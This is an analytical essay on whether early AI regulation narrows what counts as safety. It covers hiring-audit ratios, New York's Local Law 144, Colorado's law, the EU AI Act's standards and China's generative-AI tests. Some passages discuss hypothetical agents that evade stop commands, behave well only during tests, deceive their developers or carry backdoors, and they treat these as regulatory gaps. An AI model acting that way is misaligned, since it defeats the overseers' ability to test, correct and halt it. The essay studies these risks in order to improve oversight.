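This is stricter than the law, which allows a disparity if the employer can justify it. But a vendor that keeps the ratio above 0.8 spares its customers from having to justify one. Keeping to that ratio may also have got some people interviews they would otherwise have missed. Since Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public websites, they could not rule out that vendors did more in private.

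Programmers outside hiring picked up the ratio through fairness toolkits, packages of code for testing a model for bias. Watkins and colleagues examined seven of these in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. Audit-AI, pymetrics's toolkit, described the threshold as a legal requirement and extended it to uses other than employment. A tutorial in IBM's toolkit applied it to medical spending, and another company built it into a product for checking mortgage decisions. The Aequitas toolkit applied it to different measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people from each group, and counted any result between 0.8 and 1.25 as a pass.

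Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It suggested no threshold and warned users about applying measures from one setting in another. One data scientist found no threshold there and took the 80 percent figure from IBM's toolkit instead. This resembles David's account of typewriters, in which people choose a standard mainly because others already use it. Watkins and colleagues cite at least 600,000 toolkit downloads as a sign of how far the problem may have spread, but Fairlearn accounts for well over half.

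### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote the detailed rules and twice postponed the start, finally to July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

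The auditor has to calculate the same impact ratio as in the federal guidelines, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

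The median is a poor guide to how employers use scores. An employer with many applicants might interview only the top 5 percent. If two groups were equally likely to score above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1, even if one group hardly appeared in the top 5 percent.

The audits also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. An auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether the scores predict job performance. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with the law's metrics and its coverage of groups. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that already had a broader method of bias testing, and they made a version of it to fit Local Law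 144's requirements. This is a small but direct example of a company fitting its work to a narrower legal definition, though it does not show that Eticas stopped using the broader method.

The law's definition of a covered tool also became narrower. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, early versions covered most automated hiring tools. The final law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the department's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore applies if a score counts for 40 percent of a decision and two interviews count for 30 percent each, but generally not if a score from the same software and one interview count for half each.

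*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying influenced both this definition and the decision to cover only race and sex. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so how they read a vague phrase largely determines what it means in practice. Edelman's legal endogeneity depends on this kind of ambiguity.

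### Few audits and little enforcement

Some companies were ready when the law took effect. Within a month, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law did not cover (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The vendors presumably expected their customers to ask for audits.

The larger study that followed found only a few more from employers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information about 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

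Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the others broke the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software was outside the definition, or might have an audit it preferred not to publish. They call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The sample came mainly from employers that recruit at Cornell University, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse jobs.

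Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools in those reports may have been that fair, but auditors told researchers in a companion project that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Publishing a low ratio would have given evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer under federal law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

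Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024 and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted here. They were more concerned that in 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all such applicants in an audit had belonged to the group in question, which is an extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28 percent if they resembled the other applicants.

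Some audits would have been uninformative even with complete data. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case they generated the applicants' scores at random. Vendors still advertised the results. One wrote that its audit had made sure no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Symbolic compliance can produce this kind of false reassurance, which may discourage customers from asking for a better test.

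In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the system ineffective. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line, 75 percent never reached the right department.

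Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. So the problems were among companies that had made at least some effort. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement. They report that the city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look for offenders without a complaint. The city also said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but its methods could hardly have detected many.

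Local Law 144 is therefore a weak example of lock-in among employers. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. Some employers may have dropped the software or moved the report. But so few companies adopted the practice, and some of them apparently abandoned it within a year, so it had not become hard to give up.

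### Colorado's change of plan

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, including hiring, lending and housing, and required developers and users of those systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using such systems would have needed a risk-management programme, yearly impact assessments, and notices to the people affected. The law also offered some legal protection to companies that followed recognised standards such as ISO 42001, the standard Workday had been certified against.

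Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators first moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the state repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focused less on the technology and more on the results AI systems produce. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law.

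The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state published draft rules under it in October 2026, and the attorney general said he would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the earlier law. But business groups were still treating the January date as real when they commented on the draft rules later that month.

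Nobody appears to have published how much companies spent preparing for the 2024 law, or how much of that work they could reuse. A list of the decisions in which a company uses AI would help under either law, but documents written around the old definition of algorithmic discrimination are more likely to have been wasted.

The best clues come from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on its behalf for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Companies had already had more than two years' notice of some law of this kind, so either their preparation did not carry over well or the Chamber would have asked for more time anyway. Crenshaw also wants the rules to fit the compliance systems businesses already have, which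 is the pressure that the theory of lock-in predicts.

In Colorado, though, the pressure did not preserve the original definition. Legislators replaced it two years after adopting it, before it had applied to anyone. The October draft rules also cover a separate law on conversational AI from the same year, so the state was no longer focused only on discrimination. Companies that prepared early for the 2024 law ran the risk that it would change.

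### Better measures of bias

The four-fifths ratio has lasted much longer than either law's early adopters did. In May 2023, 45 years after the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied them to hiring tools that use AI. Two months later, New York's audits began to use the same ratio. How much the ratio's persistence matters depends on what people would have measured otherwise.

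Raghavan and colleagues suggest checking for differential validity, which occurs when a test predicts job performance better for one group than for another. Suppose a video test is good at identifying the best men but no better than chance for women, and passes half of each group. Its impact ratio is 1, but the employer turns away many of the best women. Psychologists already knew about such problems. Under the American Psychological Association's principles for employment tests, a test is biased if it systematically scores a group too high or too low. The principles explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes.

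Raghavan and colleagues argue that the law's emphasis on adverse impact gives vendors "little incentive" to design their methods around differential validity. A good impact ratio also removes most of the legal pressure to validate a test at all. They found no public information about validation for 13 of the 18 vendors. This fits the two-task model, with the impact ratio as the measured task and accuracy for each group as the unmeasured one.

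The evidence for crowding out is still thin. It comes from one survey of websites and an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how much validation vendors did before they adopted the ratio. Differential validity is also hard to check. The vendor needs to know how well hires in each group performed, and many employers don't keep good records of this. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Liebowitz and Margolis could reasonably say that the ratio remains in use because it needs only a count of who applied and who got through.

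That defence is weaker when the alternative is a significance test, which needs exactly the same counts. Courts already gave significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and the tests would have distinguished the second row of the table from the third. In a very large group of applicants, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so it would be sensible to report both the test result and the ratio. New York's rules require only the ratio. This is probably the best evidence in the case that a cruder measure outlasted an improvement that needed no extra data.

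Hiring software provides much less evidence about autonomy, deception or loss of control. Fourteen of the 18 vendors had 50 employees or fewer, and they sold personality questionnaires, games and video analysis. They had little reason to study whether a system could deceive its developers or escape their control, with or without the four-fifths rule. Any time they saved on impact ratios would more likely have gone into sales, accuracy or another test for bias. IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which also appear in the toolkit survey, build a much wider range of AI systems and might have to choose between working on bias and working on these other risks. Watkins and colleagues did not look at how these companies divided the rest of their safety work.

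## The EU rules for high-risk AI and the standards written for them

New York's audits check one ratio for one kind of software. The EU AI Act covers hiring software too, along with uses from exam marking to border control, and it places many more duties on the companies that build such software. Companies have been able to prepare for the high-risk duties since the European Commission proposed them in 2021, and the duties still do not apply. If early preparation can lock in a definition of AI safety, there should be signs of it in this case.

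### A product-safety law for software

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU safety law for products such as machinery, toys and lifts. Under that system, a law sets the results a product must achieve, called essential requirements, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The manufacturer checks the product and declares that it complies before selling it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the AI Act lets the company do this check without an outside inspector.

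The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the employer or public office that uses the system, has fewer duties.

CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing the main standards, have had to turn the law's idea of risk into working definitions. Their draft of the first standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment, or damage to property or the environment.

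The definition covers much more than bias and transparency. It limits the kind of harm but not its cause, so an injury counts whether the system misread a scan or ignored an instruction to stop. If the high-risk rules are narrow, it is because of the systems they cover and what companies know how to test.

### Duties that could reach an autonomous or deceptive system

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to read applications, reject some, write to the other candidates and book interviews, without a person approving each step. Hiring is on the list, so the agent's provider has all seven of these duties.

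| Duty | What the provider must do | How far it could help with autonomy or deception |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Covers harm from either, if the provider thinks to look for it |
| Data governance | Check training and test data for errors, gaps and bias | Very little |
| Technical documentation | Describe the design and the test results | Helps investigators afterwards |
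| Record-keeping | Make the system log events as it runs | Could show what the agent did, though not why |
| Transparency to deployers | Explain the system's abilities and limits to the employer | Only for limits that the provider knows about |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | The closest match to loss of control |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | Weak if the system behaves differently in tests |

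The human-oversight duty requires a "stop" button or something equivalent, as the 2021 proposal already did. This complicates Bryan and Teodoridis's point that the proposal's high-risk category put no constraint on systems that act independently. Acting independently did not make a system high-risk, but a system that was high-risk for another reason had to have an off switch. The switch only helps if somebody notices the problem in time and the system stops. If an agent works overnight, nobody may notice in time, and an agent that has learned to avoid interruption may not stop.

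Deception is harder to cover. The draft standard requires providers to write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, with numerical limits or another verifiable measure of success. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass them. The risk-management duty could in principle make the provider look for such behaviour. But CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for that duty, tells providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a note adds that this need not include experimental research. Much of the work on detecting deception by AI systems is experimental, so a provider could plausibly follow the standard without using any of that work.

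The Act separately bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This ban does not deal with a system that misleads its own developers about what it can do.

The largest gap is in the list itself. If the provider sold the same agent for writing and running computer code, it would no longer be in a listed area and none of the seven duties would apply, although the agent might be just as autonomous and just as capable of deceiving someone. The high-risk rules classify a system by its intended purpose, which the provider states. (The Act's later chapter on general-purpose models looks at what a model can do, and may cover the model inside the agent.)

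Another gap is that providers must report only serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If the recruitment agent ignored a stop command for an hour and hurt nobody, its provider would probably not have to report it. The 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also did no damage, but it was a valuable warning.

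### How a standard comes to define compliance

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and following one gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may use its own method instead. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, a provider that follows a listed standard only has to record which requirements it has met that way, while one that uses its own method also has to justify the method and supply objective evidence that each requirement is met.

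Even a company that knows a better test therefore has a reason to choose the standard one, particularly if its customers and auditors have learned to expect it. This part of the Act most resembles David's account of the typewriter keyboard, but it is easier to undo because the presumption lasts only while a public authority keeps the standard on its list.

In December 2022, 19 months before the final law was published, the European Commission issued a draft request for standards to support the "proposed AI Act" (*Draft Standardisation Request*, 2022). The draft and the formal request that followed in May 2023 both concerned high-risk systems, the focus of the 2021 proposal. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for the later chapter on general-purpose models. The standards programme therefore still follows the priorities of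 the first proposal, although the law now also covers general-purpose models. The Commission offers a code of practice for these models as a substitute, but following it does not give a company the same legal presumption.

The planned standards also indicate which parts of AI safety will be defined in detail. There are drafts on risk management, dataset quality, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness. One draft covers bias alone, while another covers human oversight, logging and transparency together. No draft in CEN-CENELEC's list is devoted to deception or loss of control. This is some evidence for a narrow definition of safety, but another explanation is that standards committees write down methods practitioners already agree on, and practitioners have been measuring bias since the 1970s.

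Some of this work should help with the neglected risks anyway. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft that includes logging, has sections on events that help people analyse hazardous situations and events that may show a system has substantially changed. Recording both kinds of event would help investigators trace an autonomous agent's actions, so γ in the two-task model is probably negative here.

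CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management, in July 2026, 15 months after the original deadline. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

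Outsiders have had trouble following how the standards are written. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Large multinational companies, many of them from outside Europe, dominate the standards committees, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an article about a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Both organisations represent companies and investors who would like lighter rules and more influence over them, but their complaint is consistent with Callander's argument that the first firms in a market push for standards that suit their own approach.

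### The first standard and ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286, the finished standard, describes how a company should organise itself to meet the Act. Under the October 2025 draft, which differs in places from the final text, the provider must write down a strategy for complying with the law and make senior managers responsible for it. The provider must also have procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers and changes to the system. After a sale, it must monitor how the system performs, including, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. It must report a serious incident within 2 days if critical infrastructure is involved, 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days otherwise.

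The clause on "new and emerging risks" would have to cover any unlisted danger. The provider must act when its monitoring or the information it collects, such as complaints and incident reports, indicates that it is not controlling a risk properly. This works for harms that leave victims or broken equipment, but a system that conceals what it is doing may produce neither until it is too late. A separate clause requires someone to keep up with technical developments where the quality system needs it, so an alert company could still learn of the danger from other people's research.

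The draft defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements. A note says this differs from ISO 9001, the ordinary standard for quality management, which also includes customers' expectations. The definition makes sense in a standard meant only to help companies obey a law, but it comes close to equating compliance with safety, a habit the Kemeny Commission criticised.

While they waited, many companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that Workday uses. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply for a certificate. It overlaps heavily with the draft European standard, EN 18286, which contains a table matching the two standards' main clauses and copies one passage on documenting failures word for word.

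ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards differ most in whose risk they deal with. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation starts from its own objectives and chooses the controls it needs, although it must also assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. The European standards start from harm to other people, and CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management specifically excludes risks to the organisation itself. A company can therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without showing that any particular product meets the Act. It can also go further than the Act, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent it from treating deception or loss of control as one of its main risks.

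Edelman's theory suggests that a widely adopted certificate would gradually become the accepted meaning of compliance. The EU has so far resisted this. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office described ISO/IEC 42001 as not fully aligned with the final Act, and the standards bodies wrote their own document instead. As with the Orange Book, companies that prepared early gained less control over the definition than they might have hoped, and the legal definition of harm stayed with the EU. But they can still use their existing procedures. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's page for the new standard, says companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system to the Act's obligations.

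### What companies did while they waited

For the German study, researchers interviewed 23 European AI providers, including the large language model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work* reports that putting a single standard into practice can realistically take six to twelve months, and that the standards bodies were considering about 35 standards, including some that the others only refer to. It estimates that compliance costs a small or medium-sized company about €200,000 a year or more.

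For a small company, that could be the salaries of two or three engineers, so the duties might compete with other safety work. But these forecasts of compliance costs do not show what the companies would otherwise have done with the money, and many small providers would never have spent it on loss of control. The trade-off matters more at a company like Mistral, whose models other businesses can build into autonomous agents.

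Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) ran a workshop, described in *Engaged AI Governance*, at a startup that makes training and support software for industry. About ten people work there in development and related jobs, and the company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. None of its products is high-risk under the Act, but its leaders decided to prepare anyway, which makes this a case of anticipatory compliance with a rule that may never apply to the company.

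Jarvers, who was also the startup's AI governance officer, condensed the parts of the Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements. The staff split into three groups, described what they already did about each requirement, and suggested improvements. They then compared the suggestions by expected effort and benefit. Some requirements matched things they wanted to do anyway, and their existing work met others. They prioritized requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and regarded those meant mainly for outside checking as box-ticking.

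Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that companies may treat such requirements superficially unless staff understand whom they protect. This suggests where symbolic compliance is likely to appear. It also fits poorly with Casper and colleagues' argument that safety documents change behaviour because outsiders can read them, since the developers at the startup cared least about that sort of duty. However, these developers worked at one small company, and the person studying them was also responsible for its compliance. The startup had also been certified before the workshop, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that certifying an organisation does not automatically make its developers aware of what the law requires of each product.

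Companies can also try to stay outside the definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways to obey the wording of the Act while defeating its purpose. A company might take its product out of the law's scope, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or move the product into a category with lighter duties. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which would give companies a reason to consider these options. Similarly, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that the rules did not cover.

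One of their examples concerns the Act's definition of an AI system, which rests partly on the system's ability to operate with some independence from people. A provider might add a human reviewer who sees the system's advice before anyone acts on it, then argue that the product no longer fits the definition. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the reviewer might do little to reduce the risk. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have documented little of this behaviour under the AI Act so far. If it became common, official records would make AI systems look less autonomous than they were.

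### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act and cites the missing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postpones the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The German study had asked for at least twelve months.

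Sources disagree about when legislators adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal text records a parliamentary vote on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the later date. According to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the presidents of the two institutions signed the amendment on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The June votes had made the delay almost certain, but a cautious company would have done much of its preparation by then.

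The amendment did not change the main definition. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and described it as keeping the Act's main provisions and its approach to risk. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects to this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

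Legislators also made marginal changes, some loosening the law and others tightening it. They narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the recitals (the explanatory part of the law) exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or automation. Legislators also weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, so some that trained their staff early did more than the law came to require. Legislators tightened the law by banning AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

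Legislators added the ban because tools for making such images had spread since the original Act. The harm was visible, it had identifiable victims, and anyone could understand it without a technical test. Loss of control has none of these features, so the speed of this change may be a poor guide to how fast legislators would respond to it.

The amendment also helps companies prepare early to deal with one risk, bias. Testing a system for racial bias, for example, usually requires data on people's race, which EU privacy law restricts. The amended Act lets more companies use such data under strict safeguards. Its recitals say that this permission should be available early so that providers can work on bias "in preparation for compliance" with the high-risk rules. This makes bias testing easier while the standards for the other duties are still unfinished. It does not necessarily mean that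 lawmakers gave bias priority over other risks, because tests for deception rarely need sensitive personal data and so did not face the same legal obstacle.

Much of the extra time is also likely to pass before the risk-management standard takes legal effect. The quality-management standard took about a year to get from its public draft to the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft is dated May 2026, and Germany's public consultation on it ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to the German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the risk-management standard takes as long, it would take legal effect between May and September 2027, roughly three to seven months before the duties for the listed uses begin. Companies in the German study expected to need six to twelve months for each standard.

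Most companies will therefore have to build to a draft again, to ISO/IEC 42001, or to their own reading of the law. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises clients not to let the new dates slow their preparation. The delay gives companies that keep preparing more time to build around the existing definition. But it also lets the drafters of the risk-management standard revise it before any company relies on it for a legal presumption of conformity. They could, for example, tell providers to check whether a system behaves differently when it is being tested. This would not require a new law, because the Act already covers the harm that might result.

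## China's content tests for generative AI

China's rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, took effect in August 2023. In February 2024, a state standards committee published the sample sizes and pass marks that a company should use to show that its service is safe. European companies, by contrast, were still waiting for most of their standards in late 2026. Chinese companies have to register a public chatbot with the government, so they can't ignore the tests the way American computer makers could ignore the Orange Book.

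This makes China a more direct test of the lock-in claim than the EU. According to the two-task model, a precise rule should draw effort towards whatever it measures, and few AI rules are as precise as China's.

### From online content to AI safety

On 25 November 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued a rule on "deep synthesis" that required companies to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT's release made the rule obsolete almost at once, and that the CAC needed new rules, with new vocabulary, within a year. This is some evidence against lock-in, although under the later rules companies must still follow the earlier one when they label images and video.

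The Chinese central government's later rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, protect other people's rights, and make their services more transparent, accurate and reliable. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the government. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company could run an autonomous agent on its own computers without these rules applying.

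TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC, added detail to the measures in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The document lists 31 risks in five groups that closely follow the duties in the measures.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
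| Prohibited political and social content | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive uses | 2 | Seriously wrong answers from a medical service | 20 |

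Prohibited content and discrimination make up 17 of the 31 risks. None of the 31 concerns a system that acts without approval or misleads its developers. "False and harmful information" covers false output to the public, whatever its cause. As with reactor design and military secrecy, the definition of risk is older than the rule, in this case TC260's. TC260 took much of it from an earlier rule on online content, which lists 11 types of illegal information and nine types of "unhealthy" information.

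### The tests

A company assesses its own service or hires an outside agency to do it. The main tests are these:

- The company checks a sample from each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy.
- People check at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and at least 96 percent must be free of all the listed risks. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, with a pass rate of 98 percent.
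- The company puts at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank that should hold 2,000 or more. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. It samples answers in three ways: by hand, by keyword, and with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories).
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a similar sample that it ought to answer.

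The questions that a model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every political question, and has to train it to answer some of them acceptably.

The pass rates are averages, so a model could pass while failing every question on one topic. A random 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of the 50 on separatism. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still reach 90 percent. Officials would be very unlikely to overlook that in practice, but the same weakness would matter for any rare and serious danger that TC260 added to the list.

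The document mentions deception once, in its fourth chapter, which requires providers to pay attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". The chapter also requires them to focus on the danger that people will use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the safety assessment covers only the fifth to the eighth chapters, so a company could report that it fully met the requirements without having tested for any of these dangers. The drafters evidently knew about the dangers in early 2024, but may have left them out of the assessment because they had no test that they trusted.

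The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard keeps the same 31 risks and pass rates but drops the sentence about deception and self-replication. It also adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Looking for backdoors partly resembles looking for deception, since in both cases the model seems normal until a particular condition arises. However, backdoors usually come from attackers, so a company could inspect for them well and still miss a model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training.

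The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But the standard supports the registration process, so a company that wants to offer a public chatbot has good reason to follow it.

### Evidence that companies built to the rule

Companies had registered 302 generative AI systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The other 64 were registered in 2023, before TC260 had finished its tests, when developers had at most an October draft to work from. This was anticipatory compliance in the sense that developers prepared before the details were settled, although the legal duty already applied.

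Some companies also knew the details early because they helped write them. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. Callander would expect the first firms in a market to shape its standards. But the government had already specified the kinds of harm in the interim measures, so the companies probably had more influence over sample sizes than over the definition of safety.

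Registration doesn't reveal much about how a model behaves in use. To meet the refusal target, a model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 questions, but the company may write the questions and mark the answers itself. TC260 also lets a company report that it has missed a requirement, if it explains why and how it will comply later. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated both documents, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

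### Loss of control in official guidance

The tests stayed much the same while the official description of AI risk kept expanding. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

| Document | Status | What it contains on deception or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures (2023) | Binding | Nothing specific |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Technical document that supports registration | One sentence, with no test |
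| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended national standard | Nothing specific; checks for backdoors |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Human control at critical stages, and emergency cut-offs |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Preventing loss of control as a principle, and an appendix on AI agents |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses Framework 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks. An appendix lists human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also covers the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, the framework also warns that AI may one day become self-aware and try to escape human control.

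Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as calling the attention to extreme risks one of the framework's most important updates. He is also listed as a main drafter of TC260-003. Helping to write a narrow test evidently did not stop him from taking the omitted risks seriously, which counts against the idea that early rules narrow the thinking of the specialists who work on them.

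TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can predict and control. The framework is still only guidance. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), published by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, which gives companies some reason to follow it.

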